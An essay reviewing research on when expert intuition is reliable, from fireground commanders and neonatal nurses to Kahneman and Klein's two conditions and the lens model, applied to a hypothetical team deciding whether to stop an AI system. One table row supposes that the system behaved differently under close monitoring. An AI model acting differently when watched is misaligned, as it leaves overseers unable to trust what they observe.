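# Whether expert intuition can be trusted in unprecedented AI crises

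## Intuition as recognition

Expert intuition is judgment that comes to an experienced person at once, without awareness of the cues that produced it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s in chess players, firefighters, nurses, clinical psychologists and others, and for much of that time they reached opposite conclusions about how far to rely on it. The question also matters to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose one company's duty team has an hour to decide whether to stop a system that is doing something nobody has seen before. Stopping it would cut off customers who depend on it, but letting it run might do more harm. The team's most experienced member looks at the logs for a minute and is sure of the answer, though she cannot explain how she reached it. Her colleagues have to decide how far to trust her judgment.

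The team faces an unprecedented AI crisis, meaning an urgent, high-stakes situation, caused by or centred on an AI system, in which people must make at least one decisive judgment with no earlier case to draw on. Other parts of the crisis may be familiar. The team may have stopped misbehaving software dozens of times and may know exactly whom to call, but it has no earlier case to help it judge whether this strange behaviour is dangerous. Intuition matters because time is short and an experienced person can sometimes recognize in seconds what would take hours to work out by analysis, but recognition depends on having seen something before.

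### Stored patterns

The idea that intuition is a form of recognition comes from research on chess. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) traces it to Adriaan de Groot, who found in the 1940s that grandmasters usually saw the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often did not consider the best moves. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that a chess master has 50,000 to 100,000 patterns in memory and recognizes them on sight. Strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn that many. Recognizing these patterns lets a master find a good move without calculating every line that might follow.

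Simon generalized this into a definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation calls up information the expert has stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. On this view, a nurse who sees that a baby is gravely ill does the same kind of thing as a person who notices that a friend looks tired, or a small child who can tell a dog from a cat. None of them has to be able to list the cues. Skilled intuition, in this sense, rests on patterns learned from experience, which separates it from a guess or a rule of thumb, though these may feel just the same.

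### Commanders at a fire

Gary Klein, a psychologist who has spent much of his career on the successes of intuition, studied the question in emergencies rather than in chess. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. The commanders averaged 23 years of experience, and all had at least 12. Each described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked, at each point where more than one action was possible, what else the commander could have done. They had expected commanders under time pressure to narrow the choice to two options and compare those.

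The commanders seldom compared options. At 127 of the 156 decision points, drawn from 32 incidents, they matched the scene to something familiar and did what they usually did in such cases. They compared options at 18, and at the other 11 they had to construct an option because the situation was unfamiliar. Most decisions took less than a minute. The commanders saw what sort of fire it was and knew what to do, without feeling that they were making a decision.

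Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. The commander takes in the scene (the colour of the smoke, the type of building, who may be inside) and recognizes it as a familiar type. The commander then knows what to expect next and which actions are usual, starting with the most typical. The commander imagines carrying out the first action at this scene and looks for problems. If there are none, the commander gives the order. If there is a problem, the commander adjusts the action, or moves on to the next one if no adjustment helps. The commander takes the first action that seems workable, without comparing options to find the best one.

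One rescue in the study followed these steps closely. A semi-conscious woman hung face down from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander first considered the standard harness. It fastens from the front, and when he imagined turning her over, he saw the danger to her and his crew. Fastening it from behind would have strained her back. He next considered a rescue strap, but it had the same fault, and he could find no other way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder. It goes on easily from behind and has a single buckle, so he called for it, less than a minute after he began considering the options. But the belt fits over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slipped out of it and fell, luckily into the arms of a ladder crew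 below. The commander realized only afterwards that a plain rope around her wrists would have worked better.

The expectations in the model matter as much as the actions. In another incident, an officer led his men into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back, and put water on it. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was growing very hot and very quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer attributed his order to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think instead that he knew how heat, sound and water normally go together at a house fire and reacted when they did not.

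The study by Klein and colleagues is good evidence that experienced people act on recognition under pressure, but rather weak evidence about how often recognition serves them well. The commanders described events from memory, a few of them more than five years old. The researchers did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way, and when a commander could think of no alternative action, the interviewers sometimes had to suggest one. More importantly, the researchers were studying how commanders decide and did not set out to measure whether the decisions were correct, though they came across errors of judgment.

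Krasuski (2015), in *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground*, doubts that fire commanders get enough practice to develop real skill. He notes that the most experienced commander in Warsaw had 1,256 hours of command in total, while he thinks skilled intuition requires tens of thousands. His requirement looks too high. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate of 10,000 hours for chess masters and add that people can acquire most skills in less time. Commanders also learn from fires they have only discussed or imagined. Still, 1,256 hours is less than a year of full-time work.

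### Nurses and sick infants

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published the best-known companion to the fireground study in 1993. According to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, they interviewed 22 neonatal intensive care nurses with an average of 13 years' experience. The nurses could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. When the interviewers took them through particular cases in detail, the nurses described a range of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague also confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme. This result is stronger than the fireground stories in one respect, because it showed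 that the cues were real and could be taught.

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same interview method to study a different disease, necrotizing enterocolitis, in which part of an infant's bowel dies. Nearly all of its early signs also appear at some point during healthy stays on the ward, so a slightly swollen belly or a change of colour means little by itself. The nurses had learned to read the signs in combination. One or two early signs from the gut made them watch more closely. Two or more together with signs of infection usually made them call a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, made them call a doctor immediately. Textbooks tended to list the signs without separating early from late.

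Militello also compared 14 highly experienced nurses with five who had spent one to three years in neonatal care, and unexpectedly found that their strategies hardly differed. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn this particular pattern. The comparison is weak evidence, because the smaller group had only five nurses and she counted the cues nurses mentioned rather than how often their suspicions proved right. But if her guess is right, people can learn some kinds of recognition in far less than the decade a chess master needs, at least on a ward where the same illness keeps coming back.

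### The case against clinical judgment

By the time Klein was interviewing firefighters, other psychologists had spent years documenting the failures of confident professionals. They started from a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from success at college to violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the clinicians' information but were more accurate in almost every case. Meehl partly blamed the clinicians' habit of ignoring how common an outcome is in general when they discussed an individual patient.

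Later work broadly supported him. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues gathered 136 such comparisons, most of them from medicine and clinical psychology. As Kahneman and Klein report the results, the formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg suggests one reason the formulas did better. He asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests, then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the same weights every time and the clinician did not, even though it contained no knowledge the clinician lacked.

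Daniel Kahneman, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on judgment, read Meehl's book in 1955 while serving in the Israel Defense Forces, where he assessed candidates for officer training through field tests and interviews. After each assessment, he felt strongly that he knew the candidate and could predict how he would do in training and eventually in combat. Figures from the training school later showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman was struck that he felt just as confident when he assessed the next candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the "illusion of validity". The senior member of the duty team may be in the position of the officer in the burning house or that of the young Kahneman, and her confidence would feel much the same in either.

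Two research traditions grew out of these beginnings. Klein's, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people at work in the field. It took shape at a meeting of about 30 researchers in 1989, the year after an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, so its founders did not think experts were infallible. Kahneman's, heuristics and biases, mostly uses controlled experiments to look for the systematic errors that rules of thumb (heuristics) produce. The two traditions disagreed partly because they used different standards. Naturalistic researchers compare professionals with the best of their peers, while heuristics and biases researchers compare them with the best possible use of the available information. A clinician can easily outperform a novice and still be less accurate than a formula. Kahneman and Klein later compared their views and agreed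 that whether intuition can be trusted depends on how regular the environment is and what chance a person has had to learn it.

### Automatic and deliberate thinking

Both camps distinguish between two kinds of mental activity, usually called System 1 and System 2. System 1 is automatic, involuntary and almost effortless, as when someone hears anger in a familiar voice. System 2 is controlled and takes effort, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24 or fills in a tax form. A well-known puzzle shows the two in conflict. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the price of the bat is a dollar higher than that of the ball. The task is to work out what the ball cost. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but that is wrong because the bat alone would then cost $1.10. The correct answer is five cents. A few seconds of System 2 thinking are enough to catch the mistake, yet about half the students at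 top American universities answer incorrectly, as do around 90 percent at some less selective ones.

Klein's recognition-primed decision model involves both System 1 and System 2, so the difference between his commanders and Meehl's formulas is not simply a difference between the two systems. An action comes to mind automatically, and the commander then deliberately imagines carrying it out. In the overpass rescue, the harness came to mind automatically, and the commander ruled it out by imagining how the crew would have to turn the woman over.

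The second part, imagining what an action will do, requires knowing how the things involved behave. The commander could imagine the rescue because he knew how harnesses, straps and bodies behave, but he did not know how a ladder belt behaves on a slender person without a coat, and he imagined that part wrongly. A member of the duty team needs a comparable understanding of an AI system to imagine the effects of stopping it, or not stopping it, when it behaves in a new way. If she lacks that understanding, her deliberate check may be no sounder than her first idea.

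Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who has long defended intuition, thinks the division is misleading. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell* he argues that there is little evidence that mental processes fall into two such clusters, and that intuition got its reputation for error from experiments on students doing unfamiliar tasks. He says experts are different. Researchers showed experienced handball players short scenes from top games, froze the picture, and asked them to choose immediately what to do next. The players could then study the frozen image and change their minds. Most of the time their first choice was better than the one they made after reflection. Novices, by contrast, do better with more time. The finding challenges the assumption that slower decisions are safer, but it concerns experts in a game whose situations they have met many times. An expert facing a system that nobody has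 seen behave this way may be closer to a novice.

### When the fire was new

The fire in Klein's study that came closest to an unprecedented crisis broke out at an oil pumping station and took almost a week to contain, while no other fire lasted more than 12 hours. Its scale and its problems were new to the local firefighters, and Klein and colleagues did not think they could count as experts there. Commanders relied on a match with something familiar at 117 of 134 decision points in the other incidents, but at only 10 of 22 at the pumping station. For the rest, they compared options or made up new ones, nearly always in a group, and they eventually brought in consultants. Every decision at the other incidents took five minutes or less, but nine of the 22 at the pumping station took longer, some of them hours.

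The novelty may not account for all of this. Several fire departments were involved, and at first nobody was clearly in command, which would push any group towards discussion. The firefighters also had time to talk, since Klein and colleagues judged that they had at least minutes to spare at 19 of the 22 decision points. A duty team with an hour could perhaps hold one such discussion before it had to act.

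## The two conditions for trustworthy intuition

The firefighters at the pumping station had fought many fires, but they had never had the chance to learn about one like that. We therefore can't decide whether to trust someone's intuition from their years on the job alone. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree about when to trust it, but after several years of work they settled on two conditions, both of which follow from Simon's idea that intuition is recognition. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next or to how a possible action turns out. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". If either condition fails, a correct intuition is luck, but if both hold, they expect people with enough talent to develop skill in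 time.

The validity of an environment is how stable the link is between its cues and what follows. The cues have to exist, but experts don't have to be able to name them. A building about to collapse in a fire very probably gives some early sign of it. A stock about to rise probably gives no public sign, because traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. Kahneman and Klein would therefore trust a fire commander's feeling about a building more than a trader's feeling about a stock, even if the trader has worked as long and feels as sure.

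An environment can be regular without anyone having had the chance to learn its patterns. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Heat weakens steel in a regular way, but those firefighters had no practice with a building in that condition. Similarly, in many unprecedented AI crises, the system may behave in a regular way that nobody has had time to learn.

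Skill at one problem may not help much with a similar one either. Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016), in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, observed experts doing a task with the same logical structure as one they were good at, but in a different context. Their performance fell sharply without the familiar cues, apparently because they had learned to respond to those cues but had not learned the underlying logic.

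### Validity and certainty

A valid environment can still be very uncertain. Poker players do not know which card will come next, but the odds are stable, so they can learn to recognize a good bet. A skilled player loses many hands and still comes out ahead over a year. Kahneman and Klein say the same of bridge and even warfare, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. An expert who is sometimes wrong may therefore still deserve trust.

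In a low-validity environment, the cues are real but weak. Few borrowers default on their loans, for example, and what a bank knows about them is only slight evidence of which ones will. People have trouble noticing such cues and applying them consistently, so a formula usually does better, though it is still often wrong. In a zero-validity environment, no cues predict the outcome, so a formula doesn't help either. Kahneman and Klein put predictions of individual stock prices and long-term political forecasts in this category, to a good approximation.

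A single job can include tasks of both high and low validity. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of a financial analyst, who can become expert at estimating what a company's stock is worth today because earnings and the going price-to-earnings ratio are a good guide. Predicting how the price will change is close to impossible. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture of skill at some tasks and none at others "fractionated expertise", and they think it is normal among professionals. So it makes little sense to ask whether a person's intuition is good in general. The senior member of the duty team may be excellent at judging whether a server is about to fail but poor at predicting what an AI system will do next.

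### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Experience can also make a person's intuition worse. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the term "wicked" for environments in which people tend to learn wrong intuitions. His best example, taken from the writer and physician Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. His feedback was prompt and seemed clear, since the patients he had picked out fell ill, so practice must have made him more confident.

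Larrick and Feiler use "wicked" more broadly, for any setting where feedback is distorted, ambiguous or late, and they call the opposite "kind". Emergency doctors see how a patient responds in the first hours but seldom learn the long-term result. Managers see how well the people they hired do, but not how the people they rejected would have done. A shopkeeper who sells out knows that demand was greater than the stock, but not by how much. Feiler and other colleagues found that people with this sort of feedback underestimate demand even when they have training in the subject and a financial reason to be accurate. Similarly, a duty team that shut down every system it was worried about would never find out which of them would have done harm.

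People can partly escape a wicked environment by learning from others. Nobody today has to taste a mushroom to learn that it is poisonous, because someone else did so long ago. But a whole profession can share a mistake and teach it to newcomers, as doctors did for centuries with bloodletting.

### The lens model

Psychologists have a way of separating the part of a judgment's accuracy that depends on the environment from the part that depends on the person. It comes from Egon Brunswik, who in the 1950s described people as seeing the world through a lens of cues. In 1964 other psychologists put the idea into mathematical form. A researcher records the cues, the person's judgment and the actual outcome in many cases, then fits two formulas. One predicts the outcome from the cues and the other predicts the person's judgment from the same cues. Each formula gives every cue a weight and adds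 up the results. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the equation that connects them:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Accuracy is the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the first formula's predictions. It measures how predictable the environment is from these cues.
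- Rs is the correlation between the person's judgments and the second formula's predictions. It measures how consistently the person uses the cues.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the weight the person gives each cue matches the weight the cue deserves.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the person knows something real that the formulas omit, such as a cue the researcher did not record or two cues that matter only in combination.

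Suppose a very good judge has a G and an Rs of 0.9, and C is zero. If Re is also 0.9, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. If Re is only 0.3, her accuracy falls to 0.24, although she is as skilful as before. Squaring these figures shows that her judgments account for about 53 percent of the variation in outcomes in the predictable environment and 6 percent in the unpredictable one. Even a flawless judge, with a G and an Rs of 1, could not achieve an accuracy above Re unless she knew something the formulas left out.

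Such unmodelled knowledge usually adds little. C averaged 0.17 in the tasks with expert judges that Karelaia and Hogarth collected. A C of that size would raise the judge's accuracy in the unpredictable environment from 0.24 to about 0.31.

A formula like Goldberg's is perfectly consistent, so its Rs in the equation is 1. Replacing the judge with a formula fitted to her own judgments would therefore raise accuracy from 0.73 to 0.81 in the predictable environment, but only from 0.24 to 0.27 in the unpredictable one, where consistency cannot make up for the missing cues.

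### Evidence for the conditions

In *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 78 papers containing nearly 320,000 judgments on 249 tasks (259 in the working paper). Accuracy averaged 0.55, while G, Rs and Re all averaged about 0.8. Judgments tended to be more accurate on more predictable tasks, with a correlation of 0.40, but accuracy correlated much more strongly with G, at 0.77. Many people therefore judged badly in quite predictable environments because they gave the cues the wrong weights. This fits the idea that people need valid cues and also have to learn them. In the field studies, people were also less consistent when the environment was less predictable, so an unpredictable setting may hurt accuracy more than the worked example suggests.

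Karelaia and Hogarth also found that people improved with practice, but that telling them the outcome after each judgment did not seem to help. They did better when told how the cues were related to the outcomes. One reason may be that a person can learn from an outcome that she was wrong but not which cue misled her, and in an uncertain task even a sound judgment sometimes turns out badly. This finding is awkward for the idea that good feedback produces skill, but it does not refute Kahneman and Klein, since most of the learning took place in laboratories and lasted only about a hundred trials on average, whereas nurses and commanders learn over years. It suggests that even rapid, clear feedback may produce skill only after a lot of repetition or with a teacher's help.

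Experts in these studies were more consistent than novices, but they did not weigh the cues better once Karelaia and Hogarth accounted for how predictable the tasks were. This average covers very different professions, however. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had disagreed about experts largely because they had studied different kinds. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had studied fields with stable subject matter, such as physics.

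Shanteau found skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, depending on the task. The skilled professions tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, also explain differences in skill by the characteristics of the task. But Shanteau looked for what the successful professions had in common after he knew which ones they were, so his lists are not an independent test.

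*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) covers 31 studies. It excludes any in which the judges received feedback along the way, in order to measure how accurate people are in their ordinary work. The table gives some of the results for professionals on particular tasks.

| Judges | What they judged | Accuracy (correlation) |
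|---|---|---|
| 13 executives, managers and sales staff | Advertising sales of *Time* magazine | 0.75 |
| 20 teachers | Kindergarten children's word knowledge at the end of the year | 0.57 |
| 43 bank loan officers | Bankruptcy of large companies | 0.51 |
| 9 nuclear medicine physicians | Coronary artery disease | 0.47 |
| 16 agency managers | Success of life insurance salesmen after a year | 0.13 |
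| 38 security analysts | Returns on securities | 0.12 |
| 30 psychologists and psychiatrists | Violence by patients in their first week on a ward | 0.12 |
| 3 pathologists | Survival time of patients with Hodgkin's disease | 0.00 |

Most of this fits the two conditions. Markets and the behaviour of individuals are near the bottom, and judgments that professionals make often and can check are higher up. The pathologists show that experienced doctors can have no measurable skill at some tasks, even in a regular science like medicine, though only three were studied. A high figure does not prove expertise. In one of the studies, 24 psychology students forecast sales with an accuracy of 0.98, presumably because the task was easy.

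Philip Tetlock's study of political experts is the best-known case of expert judgment failing. He began collecting long-term forecasts of political and economic events, and fifteen years later, Kahneman and Klein report, it was clear that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler describe such forecasters as marginally better than novices.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that political forecasters failed so consistently because history is too complex to forecast that far ahead. They ask the reader to imagine that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. Their conclusion is plausible, but Tetlock's result alone does not establish it. Political forecasters also wait years for feedback that is often ambiguous, so they might have failed even if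 the events had been somewhat predictable. Weather forecasters, by contrast, predict from reliable cues and find out the next day whether it rained. When they gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained about 90 percent of the time. But they do less well with hail than with ordinary rain or temperature.

In the review by Grove and colleagues, clinicians seldom did better than formulas. Kahneman and Klein think this mainly shows that people do poorly where cues are weak, rather than that human judgment is poor in general. The formulas were often wrong too, and no study showed clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula had found. People usually find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and quick feedback. This explanation fits predictions of suicide attempts and job turnover well. It fits diagnoses of throat infections less well, because a laboratory test can settle those in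 days, yet the formulas did much better there too. Formulas can also do better where validity is very high, as with automatic trains at airports, because people's attention lapses.

### What Kahneman and Klein still dispute

Kahneman and Klein still disagree about what to do when a problem is new, as an unprecedented AI crisis would be. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that most business decisions fall short of high validity but have enough structure for an executive's intuition to be useful. Kahneman would trust experts on things they have dealt with many times, as surgeons have with a common operation, but he trusts intuition less than Klein does when a problem is unique or nearly so.

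Klein and Kahneman disagree less in practice than this suggests. Klein thinks people should always check a gut feeling deliberately before acting on it. Kahneman accepts that people who are short of time have to follow their intuition. They may have nothing better, but a deadline does not make their intuition more accurate.

Klein and Kahneman also disagree about when to listen to intuition. Klein wants to hear intuitions early, because experience helps people recognize which information matters, and because methods that prevent errors can also prevent insights. Kahneman would postpone intuition until the evidence has been gathered. For instance, someone who names a price early in an acquisition will give that number too much weight afterwards.

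Klein and Kahneman differ on checklists for similar reasons. Klein likes them for repetitive work, such as preparing a plane for take-off. In a confusing situation, he says, it takes expertise to tell whether the condition that triggers an item has been met. Kahneman thinks checklists are most needed where validity is low, because they can restrain overconfidence. His checklist would cover how people reached a decision, for example whether their information came from several sources or from one that everybody had repeated. Both like Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why.

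Neither Kahneman nor Klein offers data that would settle these disagreements. They describe their sharpest differences as emotional and say they have different hunches about how often intuition goes wrong. Kahneman seems to have the better case on unique problems, since Klein's own conditions give little reason to trust recognition when people have had nothing to learn from. Klein's point about early intuitions is still worth keeping, because a person can report that something looks wrong and her colleagues can investigate without assuming she knows what it is.

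### Rules of thumb under uncertainty

Gigerenzer objects to the standard psychologists have used to judge intuition. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell* he distinguishes risk, where people know everything that could happen, from uncertainty, where they cannot know all the possible outcomes. The mathematics of rational choice works for risk. Under uncertainty, he argues, a simple rule of thumb can lead to better decisions than an elaborate calculation. One such rule is to take the first option that comes to mind. It worked for the experienced handball players because options tended to occur to them in order from best to worst.

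Gigerenzer also thinks that many psychologists have a "bias bias", a tendency to see errors in intuition where there are none. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a commentator blamed people's fear of the virus on their neglect of low probabilities, when nobody yet knew whether the probability was low. After hundreds of thousands had died, other critics blamed people for underestimating how fast the virus would spread. Gigerenzer's complaint is fair, because there was no sound basis for calling the early fear a mistake. But it does not show that the fear came from skill, and even if people were right about this virus, they may be wrong about the next one.

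Gigerenzer's defence of intuition depends on much the same conditions as Kahneman and Klein's. He defines intuition as a feeling that rests on long experience, and he says that learning from experience requires feedback. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* contrasts the regression version of the lens model with a "fast-and-frugal" version that he and others developed. It adds that researchers using the regression version have concentrated on how accurate people are and less on how they think. The simpler fast-and-frugal rules may well describe a hurried expert more realistically. But a person who relies on one or two cues has to know which ones matter, and Karelaia and Hogarth conclude from their data that this takes some expertise.

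Gigerenzer's argument is stronger as a warning about formulas. Kahneman and Klein agree that people can build a useful formula only if they know which variables matter, can measure the outcome, have a body of similar cases and do not expect conditions to change much. An unprecedented crisis may meet none of these requirements. Even if the duty team has good reason to doubt its senior member's intuition, a risk score may be no better.

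### Knowing validity in advance

The conditions are also hard to apply in advance. Kahneman and Klein admit that it is not always easy to determine how valid an environment is, and in Tetlock's case it took fifteen years. The reasoning also becomes circular if experts' failure is the only evidence that an environment has low validity, because low validity then cannot explain the failure. The lens model partly avoids this circularity, because researchers can estimate Re from cues and outcomes without looking at any expert's judgments. But they need to have recorded the right cues in many past cases, so they cannot calculate Re for a crisis with no precedent.

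People can sometimes judge validity by reasoning about causes instead. Kahneman and Klein argue this way that a failing building should give warning signs and that a stock about to rise should not. The duty team could likewise ask whether it has any reason to expect its senior member's cues, whatever they are, to appear before harm and not at other times. If the team does not understand the system well, it may have no good answer.

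It is easier to check how much practice she has had. Her colleagues can ask how often she has made this particular kind of judgment and how soon she found out whether she was right. If she has never made one before, that is enough reason not to rely on her certainty, however valid the environment is. If she has made many, they still need to ask where her feedback came from, since the typhoid doctor also had a long record of correct predictions.

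## Which judgments in an AI crisis experience can support

The two conditions supply most of an argument for distrusting an expert's certainty in an unprecedented AI crisis:

1. A person has skilled intuition about something only if there are valid cues and she has learned them.
2. An unprecedented AI crisis calls for at least one decisive judgment whose cues nobody has learned.
3. Nothing else makes a gut feeling reliable on such a judgment.
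4. An expert's certainty about that judgment is therefore weak evidence that she is right.

Experts still have a large role under this argument. It applies only to the judgments described in the second premise, and a confident expert may be right about those too. Its usefulness depends on whether a team can identify those judgments.

### Learned cues

Larrick and Feiler cite several researchers who stated the first premise's requirement before Kahneman and Klein did. Bonner (1990) tested auditors on two kinds of risk assessment and found that knowledge of the particular task helped experienced auditors choose and weigh cues. Years in the profession seem to help partly because they include practice at that task.

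But experts also cope with situations they have never met. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* compared trainee and fully licensed doctors at work in emergency medicine. As conditions varied, the licensed doctors changed how they set goals for patients and how they reduced uncertainty, while the trainees did not. The newsletter writer jtpeterson goes further in *Frequently Asked Questions on Expertise*, saying that experts often have to recognize patterns they have never seen, though he admits that it is hard to explain how.

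Kahneman and Klein offer an explanation in their discussion of creative intuition. They describe a test in which people look for one word that goes with three others, such as "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find the answer quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. Someone can solve the puzzle without ever having seen the three words together, as long as she knows skydive, skylight and skyrocket. Kahneman and Klein think that chess players like Fischer and Kasparov, who saw what other grandmasters missed, were also finding valid patterns in memory. The emergency doctors may have done something similar, since each shift is different but most of what happens on it is familiar. So the first premise stands, but it requires only that the cues be familiar, even if the situation as a whole is new.

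### Kinds of novelty

The second premise is partly true by the definition of an unprecedented crisis, but the word puzzle shows that a judgment can lack a precedent and still depend on cues people learned elsewhere. The premise holds only if people haven't learned any relevant cues, either because none exist or because nobody has had the chance to learn them.

The firefighters in the skyscraper Kahneman and Klein describe had no such chance. Their paper does not name the building, but the description fits the World Trade Center in 2001. Almost no one that morning believed the towers might collapse, according to the official commission's findings, reported in HeraldNet's *Sept. 11 report a jolt*. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that engineers had assured fire commanders for years that the towers could withstand the crash of a Boeing 707, and a lieutenant said his colleagues stayed inside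 so long because they did not expect the building to come down. A federal investigation later found that aircraft debris had stripped the fireproofing from the steel, according to ENR (2004). If the fireproofing had stayed in place, the steel would probably not have become hot enough for the towers to collapse.

Another lieutenant told the Los Angeles Times that chiefs had called for an evacuation before the collapse, and that he was sure people had realized the steel would weaken after burning for a while. If he was right, some of them worked out the danger from what they knew about steel, without having seen such a building fall. Someone who understands the mechanism may likewise be able to help in a situation whose regularities nobody has learned yet, though nobody can help if there are no regularities to find. An AI system's behaviour has causes that such a person might work out, but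 what several companies and governments will do to one another over the following months may have almost no regularities.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, offer a finer classification, with six ways in which the setting where a person learned can match or fail to match the setting where she now has to judge. Their example is a manager who uses a test to choose job applicants. The right-hand column of the table adds invented counterparts from the duty team's work.

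| How past experience relates to the present case | The manager's experience | The duty team's experience |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | The test predicts performance perfectly | A routine restart goes the same way every time |
| They match apart from chance variation | The test predicts performance imperfectly | Servers fail in familiar ways |
| The past covers only part of the present | The manager never sees how rejected applicants would have done | The team has seen only weaker AI systems |
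| The present covers only part of the past | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager does not know | A new filter removes the harmless alarms, and the team does not know |
| They overlap, but something distorted the past | New employees get excellent mentors, which improves their work | The team has watched the system only under close monitoring, which affected its behaviour |
| They have nothing in common | The manager goes by applicants' looks | The team goes by how calm the system's explanations sound |

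Hogarth and colleagues call the first two settings kind and the other four wicked. More experience may not help in the wicked ones, because a larger sample can have the same gap or distortion as a small one. People usually assume that the past matches the present, and even those who know something is missing have no clear way to correct for it. But a changing environment need not be wicked if people can learn how it changes, as they learn the seasons. A developer whose systems improve at a steady rate might learn roughly what to expect from the next one, but that experience would not prepare it for a sudden jump.

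### Fractionated expertise

No event is wholly new. Even the strangest AI crisis would involve computers, passwords, managers and telephone calls, and people have plenty of experience with all of these. But this experience only gives them fractionated expertise, with skill at some of the judgments a crisis requires and none at others.

Kahneman and Klein say that auditors may be expert with "hard" data, such as the money customers owe a company, but do much worse with "soft" data, such as signs of fraud. They heard this from Shanteau in conversation and cite no measurements, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence. Researchers have measured the skill of weather forecasters more closely. Stewart and colleagues (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that temperature and precipitation forecasts were highly accurate, and that forecasters largely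 agreed with one another and did better than a forecasting model then in use.

The evidence is less encouraging for rarer and more violent weather. Hammond and Lusk (1991), in *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks*, report on forecasts of microbursts, the sudden downdraughts that can bring down an aircraft. The forecasters had worked together for years, but they hardly agreed at all about the warning sign they considered most important when they watched storms in conditions like those of their normal work. They saw much the same thing in the raw data but drew different inferences from it, and they agreed less about signs that were further from the data. When the researchers told them the values of the warning signs, they agreed more about the chance of a microburst. Forecasters who contradict one another can't all be right, though agreement wouldn't prove that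 they were. Similarly, the duty team might agree on which files a system opened but disagree entirely about why.

Kahneman and Klein had different cases of fractionated expertise in mind. Klein thinks of people who do their usual task in an unfamiliar situation, like a doctor treating a patient whose illness is new to her. Kahneman thinks of people who use their knowledge for a new purpose, like a financial analyst who goes on to predict share prices. An AI crisis could easily produce both. An engineer who has stopped many programs may have to stop one that behaves unlike any of them, and an hour later her managers may ask her what the government will do. Because she knows more about the system than anyone else there, they may not notice that this question isn't about the system.

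### Other possible sources of reliability

The third premise would be false if a gut feeling could be reliable for some reason other than learned cues. The rules of thumb that Gigerenzer defends are one possible reason. But Hogarth and colleagues argue that a successful rule works where the setting a person learned in overlaps with the one she now faces. For example, people asked which of two cities is larger often pick the one whose name they recognize, which works if recognition correlates with size. Nobody knows which familiar features correlate with danger in a new kind of AI behaviour, so a rule of thumb has no better basis there than other intuitions.

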